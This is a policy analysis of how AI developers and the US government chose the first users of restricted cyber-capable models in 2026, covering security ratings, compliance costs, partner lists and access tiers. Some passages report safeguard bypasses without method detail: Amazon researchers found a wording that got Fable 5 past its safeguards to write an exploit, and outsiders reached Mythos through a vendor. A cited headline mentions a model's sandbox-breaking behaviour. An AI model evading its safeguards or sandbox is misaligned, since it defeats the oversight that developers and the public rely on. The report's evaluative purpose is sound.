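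The rating company's own figures look much stronger. Bitsight's *From the Server Room to the Board Room* reports that, among 27,458 companies, those rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) reports that the insurance broker Marsh McLennan also found a significant correlation between Bitsight's measures and incidents. Bitsight sells the ratings, but its result is consistent with the small improvement that Hu and colleagues found, because Bitsight compared the two ends of the scale and a rating may reflect size and sector as well as security practice. A gatekeeper has reason to look harder at an applicant with a very low rating, but the difference between 650 and 700 probably doesn't matter.

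The evidence on certificates is mixed. DSIT's evaluation cites insurance data from 2022 in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cites a figure of 92% from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. Certified organisations probably make fewer claims partly because of which firms choose to get certified. In DSIT's survey, certified organisations rated their concern about cyber attacks at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never had the certificate, and most certified organisations thought they would have put the controls in place anyway. Cyber Essentials is also meant to stop common attacks, including those by people with little skill, so a low rate of insurance claims does not mean that a firm could keep out a team trying to steal a restricted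 model.

There is better evidence that the quality of an audit matters. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied audits of public companies' accounts, which include tests of computer systems. Some auditors improved these tests after the US audit regulator criticised their work or after another client had a breach. Neither event depended on the client's own security, so a client's existing carefulness is unlikely to explain a later fall in its breaches. Clients of the auditors that improved were significantly less likely to suffer a breach. Liu studied financial audits, not SOC 2, but the results suggest that a gatekeeper should ask who carried out an audit and what they tested. *STRisk* (2024) cites earlier research that found a smaller effect from outside audits in general, in which firms that had them went 10% longer between breaches.

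### Whether larger firms are more secure

Larger firms have more recorded breaches. Hu and colleagues think attackers are more likely to target large organisations and sectors that hold attractive data, such as healthcare. A gatekeeper who ranked applicants only by predicted breaches would therefore tend to prefer small firms.

Judging safety practice by breaches alone would be unfair to a large firm with good security, because it has more accounts and machines for an intruder to try. Suppose a firm with 100,000 employees has a 20% chance of a breach in three years, and a firm with 100 employees has a 1% chance. The large firm is 20 times as likely to have a breach. But a thousand of the small firms, which together employ as many people as the large one, would have about ten breaches, against an expected 0.2 for the large firm. Per employee, the large firm would have one-fiftieth as many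 breaches. Hu and colleagues measured how well size predicts breaches, not how well large firms defend themselves.

Security spending, which large firms can more easily afford, is not a clear guide to a firm's safety practice either. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) cites a study in which security investment reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones. *STRisk* also cites a correlation between security investment and a higher risk of a breach. This is probably because many firms spend more after an attack, and firms with valuable data both spend more and attract more intruders, not because protection causes breaches. These studies don't show whether larger firms have better security relative to their exposure.

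A gatekeeper doesn't need to measure safety practice across the whole firm. If a bank with 100,000 employees lets 20 engineers use the model on separate machines, the gatekeeper only needs to assess the exposure from those engineers and machines. A software company that gives all 200 employees access has ten times as many accounts to protect. The number of people with access is also easier to check than a firm's general quality.

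### Contractors

According to Fortune, the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor in April had been using the model since its release about two weeks earlier. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating the report. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

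The episode implies that a gatekeeper should vet every outside company through which someone could reach the model, including the developer's own contractors. Certifying or rating only the partner would not be enough, because its suppliers may have much weaker security.

Hu and colleagues found some support for looking at a firm's suppliers. Adding details such as the number of suppliers, their ratings and their past breaches raised their model's accuracy from 77.8% to 78.7%. The gain is small, but not much less than what the firm's own rating contributed.

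### Applicants that build AI models

Some applicants, including Google, build AI models, and a gatekeeper might also want to know how responsibly they handle their own. The most recent independent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control). Their evidence, gathered up to 3 June, came from public documents and a survey of the companies.

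The highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index was a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index was not designed to measure custody, meaning whether a company can stop a model from leaking. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, for instance, which has no direct bearing on custody. Microsoft, an Anthropic launch partner that also develops AI, is not among the nine companies graded. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute publishes only average grades, so a gatekeeper can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

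Companies can also raise their grades without becoming much safer. The institute lists publishing a full safety framework among the ways to improve a score with "relatively modest effort". A written framework is useful, but the institute also warns that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI have a conflict of interest too, because they came first and second and either could cite the index as a neutral reason to turn away a rival. The index is more useful as a warning about companies with failing grades than as a way to choose between Google DeepMind and a company a few tenths of a point below it.

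### What it costs to prove merit

A fair criterion can favour established firms if proving compliance costs every firm about the same. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reveals updated cost estimates for CMMC implementation* reports the department's estimate that the stricter CMMC route costs a small organisation nearly $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. The larger organisation pays only about 12% more, although its revenue may be a thousand times as high.

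Singer (2021) told the Small Business Committee of the US House of Representatives about a real small firm that supplied parts to the defence department and expected $875,000 in revenue that year. Singer estimated the firm would have to spend 10% of its revenue over three years to comply with an earlier version of CMMC. The table applies two other estimates to the same firm, assuming its revenue stays level.

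| Estimate | What it covers | Cost over three years | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Assessment and yearly confirmation | $104,670 | 4% |
| Singer | Getting compliant | About $262,500 | 10% |
| SBA | Total compliance | $593,800 | 23% |

The department's figure is the lowest partly because it leaves out the security measures themselves, which contractors already had to have in place by the end of 2017. The highest comes from the Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), whose job includes speaking up for small firms. Its Office of Advocacy had already told the department that the department's estimate was too low (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026).

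For a firm with annual revenue of $1 billion, the department's $118,000 would be about 0.004% of three years' revenue. Alphabet, a much larger firm, paid $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018, according to Schoenfeld, which was about 0.005% of its revenue that year. Singer's figure covers much more than audit fees, so it isn't directly comparable with Alphabet's, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap of about two thousand times between them.

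The burden falls mainly on very small organisations. A 200-person maker of hospital software with $40 million in revenue could probably afford even the cost the SBA estimates, about 0.5% of its revenue a year. It might still decide not to pay, because it would bear the whole cost while hospitals and patients got much of the benefit. A free project such as FFmpeg may have almost no revenue, so the requirement could shut it out no matter how well its volunteers write code.

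Established firms also tend to have the certificates already, for reasons unrelated to restricted models. In DSIT's survey, 35% of Cyber Essentials users said their main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it. Schoenfeld found that companies that manage data for corporate customers were more likely to have SOC audits. A gatekeeper that asks for these certificates therefore partly selects firms by their customers. An equally careful newcomer has to pay for certification that an established government supplier already has.

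The defence department ran into the same problem with CMMC, and in July 2026 it suspended the phase that would have required outside assessments from November. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the department said the cost of complying was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and the government still checks some of them. This is much cheaper, but it brings back much of the reliance on contractors' word that CMMC was meant to end. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported that the review was still under way at the end of August.

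A shortage of assessors adds to the problem. The SBA counted about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small businesses that would have had to comply, though some of those businesses could have assessed themselves. Small firms warned during the rulemaking that they would be certified last. Even the department's own assessors usually need three to six months to plan and schedule a visit. A firm that started the process when a restricted model came out could not finish within a thirteen-day access window. If a gatekeeper required this kind of proof, only firms that already had it could get access.

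## How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their first users

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their first users within weeks in the spring of 2026, less time than a small firm would have needed to get most security certificates. Anthropic mainly invited organisations, while OpenAI mainly let people apply and checked their identities, though it also picked the users of its most permissive models. By the autumn both companies were taking applications for most kinds of access, but they still chose the users of their strongest cyber tools case by case.

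### Project Glasswing

Anthropic counts itself among Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the other eleven are the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the chip and network-equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said it chose them because billions of people depend on the infrastructure they run. It described the more than 40 other organisations it admitted in April only as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure.

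Members could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, but set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover these charges. It also committed $4 million to organisations that work on open-source security.

The roughly 150 members Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries, and many maintained code that other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

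Anthropic wrote that the new members all had code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that an attack could affect 100 million people, which is a measure of H (the harm from an attack). Its security requirements relate to l (the chance of a leak), but it gave no similar information about r (the difference the model makes). Under its published grounds, a neglected supplier and a company with a huge security team would look equally deserving if attacks on them could affect the same number of people.

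Counting people also gives the number affected more weight than the severity of the harm. Software for hospitals that treat five million patients a year would fall far short of 100 million, even if its failure killed patients. Anthropic said the figure applied to most members, so it may have made exceptions for such cases. The June announcement does not name the 150 new members or any organisations that Anthropic turned down, and it does not give the security requirements or the method behind the estimate.

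In the spring, non-disclosure agreements limited how far the benefits of Project Glasswing could spread beyond its members. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected that the agreements kept members from sharing critical flaws they found through the programme. Other companies running the same software could therefore have remained exposed. According to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), Anthropic responded to his letter by adding exceptions that let members share such information responsibly.

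### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began in February with Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosened safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cyber work, for people who proved their identity. Those safeguards monitored for suspicious activity and could interrupt honest security researchers as well as intruders. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) reports that individuals prove their identity by photographing a government-issued ID, and a company called Persona processes the image. Researchers and teams that wanted more capable or more permissive models could express interest in a separate programme, which OpenAI described as invite-only. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

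A week after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, with users in the highest ones getting GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

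Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up to support the programme, including eight banks and asset managers. It described them as "already world-renowned for enterprise security leadership". A good reputation may suggest that a company would guard the model well, but it does not measure how much harm the company would prevent. Reputation is also hard to reconcile with objective criteria, because a capable but obscure firm cannot gain one by applying.

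The first four recipients of credits were specialists. Socket and Semgrep help companies check third-party code, and Calif and Trail of Bits research vulnerabilities. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, sees two aims in the announcement, to support specialist defenders and to test the tools in some of the most complex corporate systems. The second aim helps explain the choice of banks, but a company's usefulness as a test site is different from how much harm its access would prevent. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing bodies in the US and UK.

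OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access to GPT-5.5 that the company began offering in May. Every customer got the standard model. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use logins that resist phishing, in which a fake website captures a password. Organisations could instead state that their own login system gave this protection.

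On 11 May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines its models with its code-scanning product and a network of partners. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Oracle, Akamai, Fortinet and Zscaler as launch partners. In June, OpenAI added Patch the Planet, a project with Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers fix flaws. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects had committed to it, including curl and Python.

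By August, the Daybreak partner programme had 16 named members. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists service firms such as Accenture, IBM and KPMG alongside security vendors such as Sophos and Fortinet. These partners use the models on behalf of their customers, who never get direct access, so a hospital that wanted this help would have to hire a partner. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, firms apply to become partners by filling in a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work is "a good fit".

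### Invitation and application

In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview, so it limited the model to a small group. OpenAI believed its safeguards were good enough to deploy its current models broadly. It also wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

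Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models. Mythos Preview was far more capable than Anthropic's public models, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable.

Fewer refusals can make a big difference, though. CyberScoop reported an OpenAI comparison in August in which the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of cyber requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. OpenAI therefore took a risk when it gave such models to more people, and it chose those users more carefully than it chose ordinary members of Trusted Access for Cyber.

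Anthropic also took applications where it thought the risk was lower. In the spring it opened the Cyber Verification Program, which removed some cyber blocks from its public Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. According to the newsletter, Anthropic probably looked for public work tied to an organisation, such as published research or conference talks. If so, the process would favour people who publish over a hospital's IT staff, who rarely do. But this account of Anthropic's criteria is an inference from a few early cases.

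Other applicants did not get access. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Claude Opus 4.8 was blocking most requests. Anthropic had told the developer to apply through Cursor, which had no way to do so yet and planned to offer one to its enterprise customers first. Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping records of their requests, and referred them to their Anthropic sales representative. Anthropic needs these records to detect misuse, but the organisations that insist on such contracts may have the most sensitive data.

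A gatekeeper that invites users can compare how much harm each organisation could prevent, and can reach a water company that would never have applied. But it will only invite organisations it has thought of. If organisations apply instead, unknown firms can put themselves forward, and there is a record of who was refused. The gatekeeper can also check thousands of applicants' identities at low cost. Those checks are enough if there is room for every honest defender, but if places are scarce, the gatekeeper still has to rank applicants by something other than identity.

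### Who the named partners are

The table sorts the outside organisations that each company named in April, with a stock-market listing as a rough sign of size. It includes only well-known commercial ties, so the last two rows are probably incomplete.

| | Anthropic, 7 April (11 names) | OpenAI, 16 April (17 names) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Cisco, NVIDIA, Oracle |
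| Security and network companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps, Zscaler |
| Banks and asset managers | JPMorganChase | Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, US Bank |
| Non-profits | Linux Foundation | None |
| Listed companies, or parts of one | 10 | 15 |
| Supplies the developer or sells its models | AWS, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | NVIDIA, Oracle |
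| Has invested in the developer, or agreed to | Amazon (owner of AWS), Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | NVIDIA |

Nearly all the organisations named are large, established American companies. The Linux Foundation and two private security firms, iVerify and SpecterOps, are smaller. Five organisations are on both lists: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks.

Almost half of Anthropic's launch partners supply it or sell its models. Customers could buy Mythos Preview from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But these three companies are critical enough that they would have been strong candidates without any commercial tie. The eight financial firms on OpenAI's list are harder to explain by how many people their fixes would protect, because a bank that fixes its own systems mainly protects its own customers. Banks are also large potential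 buyers of AI, though an attack on one could do enough damage to justify its place.

The lists do not show which of these organisations were already customers. Project Glasswing members become paying customers once they use up their credits, so the programme creates commercial ties. To find out whether a tie influenced a choice, an outsider would need to know when each contract began.

The eleven members Anthropic named were only about a fifth of its April members, and about one in 18 of its members after June. The rest could include many small organisations. Some members have named themselves, such as the security company Sophos, which joined both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's partner programme and protects more than 625,000 organisations. Adding them does not make the list representative, because a security vendor can use its membership in marketing, while a power company may prefer not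 to reveal that it has flaws to fix. OpenAI's April list includes organisations that signed up to support the programme, but does not show which of them had GPT-5.4-Cyber.

### Flaws found and fixed

By 22 May, Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical). Cloudflare found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less serious ones. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

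Patching was the bottleneck in the open-source work. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them (14%). This was partly a matter of timing, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. That same spring, companies that scanned their own code with a public Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference to companies being able to fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

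By October the totals were much larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had found another 5,500, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Over 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches at more than 9,300, about 7% of the flaws. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the partner figures come from only 33 organisations. That would be about right if the other 170 or so members had found nearly as much on average. They may have found less, because most members joined in June and those with impressive results may have been more willing to report them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the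 organisations sorted their findings in different ways.

In November the security firm VulnCheck published a much less flattering count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which analysed the public ledger where Anthropic tracks the flaws it finds in open-source software. Anthropic had marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and it had withdrawn 419. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also criticised a newer Anthropic tool that leaves maintainers to check the findings. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

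The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the findings, but most of the findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had sent maintainers another 4,866. The share marked as fixed is still low measured against those, at about 4%.

VulnCheck's count also covers only part of Anthropic's work, because the ledger contains only open-source findings, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix do not appear in it. The 217 fixes are therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic chose good partners, and better evidence that sending maintainers reports without help to fix the flaws does little good. In August Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers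 secure their projects, SecurityWeek reported. Credits pay for more use of the model, but the maintainers' main shortage was people's time.

OpenAI has published less about what its partners found than about its own searches. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the project's cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. It also cites a CyberScoop report that the owners had patched all the flaws that OpenAI presented with the model. OpenAI probably helped by sending patches with its critical findings, but the Linux kernel also has far more people to review patches than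 most open-source projects.

### Complaints about who was left out

Both companies faced the complaint that they had left defenders exposed. HaystackID, a company that handles data for legal cases and investigations, wrote in June that defenders outside Project Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". The complaint is strongest where attackers can soon get a similar model. Anthropic replied that it was working as fast as it could towards a general release, and that in the meantime outsiders could use its public models and many of the tools it had built for its partners. This answer is reasonable for common flaws, which public models can often find, but weaker for the subtle flaws that made Mythos Preview worth restricting.

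OpenAI admitted far more people but still drew complaints, partly about how much the ordinary tiers allowed. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers object to the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for general defensive work. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has said it will widen access as it gets better at verifying users and monitoring misuse. In November it also backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money. Willison also criticised the April announcement of the scheme as difficult to follow.

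### How access works now

In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its vetted tier for penetration testing and exploit development. International Business Times names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users. OpenAI planned to give the model to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. It rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability and by default accepts automated requests only from networks it has approved.

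Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk cyber requests and has the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer them instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), security teams can apply for the restricted Mythos 5.2, and companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it through Anthropic's code-scanning product without applying. Since October, three tiers have replaced the separate programmes, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out who can apply for each.

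| Tier | Who can apply | Users allowed | What the applicant needs | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Proof of identity, a description of the work and basic login security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | 75 | Stricter security and evidence of authorised offensive testing | Two weeks, currently longer |
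| Specialized Access | Organisations | 25 | Authority to test systems such as power grids, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The important step is from Defense Access to Red Team Access. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 fifty attempts at multi-stage cyber operations under each tier's safeguards. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked nothing and the model completed 34, about the same success rate as with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic can therefore use light checks for Defense Access, because someone who got in dishonestly would gain much less than with Red Team Access.

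Red Team Access requires more from firms without a public record. An established testing company needs only one proof of standing, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must show that it registered at least a year ago, describe its services publicly, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Meeting these requirements costs far less than a formal audit and gives an unknown firm a way to qualify. Applicants vouch for their own security controls, much as US defence contractors do while CMMC assessments by outside assessors are suspended.

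Anthropic has also published reasons for refusing an organisation. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that someone could divert the model or compel the organisation to hand over access, and says Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic published none of this when it chose its first partners in April.

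But the earlier choices still affect access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already use. A new applicant does not qualify for that tier just by operating critical infrastructure. A power company that Anthropic invited in June can therefore have more permissive access than an otherwise identical one that applied in October and met only the criteria for a lower tier. Anthropic had a practical reason for this, since a lower tier would have put new blocks on work that members were already doing. Members keep this advantage until a new model requires fresh approval.

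## How the US government came to choose trusted partners

Under Anthropic's October rules, the US government takes part in reviewing applications for the company's most permissive tier. Officials had wanted a say in access decisions since at least April, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. In June, officials themselves approved the first users of new models. The government had no rules for choosing them at the time, and it has kept secret the rules it wrote afterwards.

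### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because, CBS News reports, he did not want the government to slow innovation. The Information reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had already briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on a planned order. Under that plan, developers would have shared models with officials up to 90 days before public release. Cloud providers, chip makers, security firms and banks also sent people to the briefing. Companies of these kinds fill most of the first partner lists, so some likely recipients heard about the plan before it became policy.

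The signed order, as published by the White House, allows up to 30 days. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber skills and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn why its model did or did not qualify.

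Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with the government to select trusted partners. News reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Under the order, they come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", so the government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

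The order states two purposes for selecting partners, "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", but no criteria. The infrastructure purpose is close to criticality, and a gatekeeper could use it to justify choosing a water company over a chain of clothes shops. "Secure innovation" would fit almost any technology company. Neither purpose covers how much difference the model would make to an applicant or whether the applicant could keep the model safe. The only security conditions in section 3 apply to the government's own access. Another part of the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but it doesn't give these organizations priority in the selection of partners.

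The order also does not say who prevails if a developer and the government want different partners. The framework is voluntary, so a developer could in theory ignore the government's wishes, and section 3 cannot be used to authorize compulsory licensing. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so officials can still use a different law to hold a model back. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a firm that officials pass over would have to sue under some other law. It could hardly show that officials had misapplied criteria, because the order contains none.

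The White House fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, includes an assurance that the administration is not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Outsiders have little chance of checking that assurance without selection criteria.

### The directive against Anthropic

Ten days later, the government used one of its existing powers to require a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21pm on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public. It could not check every user's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details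 of the security concern.

The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same task. Many found the same flaws, and all eight listed in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

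Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but a critic with no stake in Fable agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models did not already pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That might justify putting pressure on the company, but it is not evidence that the technique was dangerous.

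Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service, so it presumably lost business when the models went offline. That makes a commercial motive for the complaint less likely. The episode still illustrates the value of contacts. According to Mayer Brown, the directive came after a US company approached senior officials. A ten-person security firm that found the same weakness might not have got a meeting.

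The directive also stretched export law. The Commerce Department relied on powers to control emerging technologies and to keep sensitive items from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it novel to apply such powers to an AI model, or to remote use of one. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

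Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 on 26 June by exempting the organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts their number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick's letter mentions "diversion risks", the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands, so officials evidently gave some weight to whether an organisation could keep the model secure. How they compared organisations is unknown, and GovConWire, citing The Epoch Times, reported that the department disclosed neither the number of organisations nor the criteria.

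Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so every organisation on it had a reason to stay on good terms with the department, however good its security was.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations, and wrote that it was still working with the government to extend access to other members of Project Glasswing, at home and abroad. Officials apparently still had a say in who got Mythos 5, even though the licence requirement had gone.

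Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but objected on 12 June that the directive did not follow a transparent and fair process set out in law. By the end of the month, it had also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for joint research. Google could match that offer, but a developer with fifty employees could not, and so would have less to bargain with if officials restricted its model.

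### About twenty approved customers

While Anthropic was negotiating, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science policy office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected them to approve each customer. The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies, which OpenAI did not name.

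OpenAI's announcement described its partners as ones "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it had sent officials a list. But chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman also complained in public. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported.

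Altman was right to separate the two. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Such tests can establish how dangerous a model is, but not whether a bank or a maker of hospital software would prevent more harm with it.

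Officials approved these customers before they had a standard to judge them by. The order gave them until 1 August to set the classified threshold and design the selection process. OpenAI's own assessment put GPT-5.6 Sol below the company's "Critical" level. Quartz described the result as a "government-curated access list" that went beyond the voluntary review in the order. The harm to excluded firms was probably small, because they waited only thirteen days. But outsiders could not tell whether officials had looked for the most critical companies or had only struck a few names from a list of favourite customers that OpenAI proposed.

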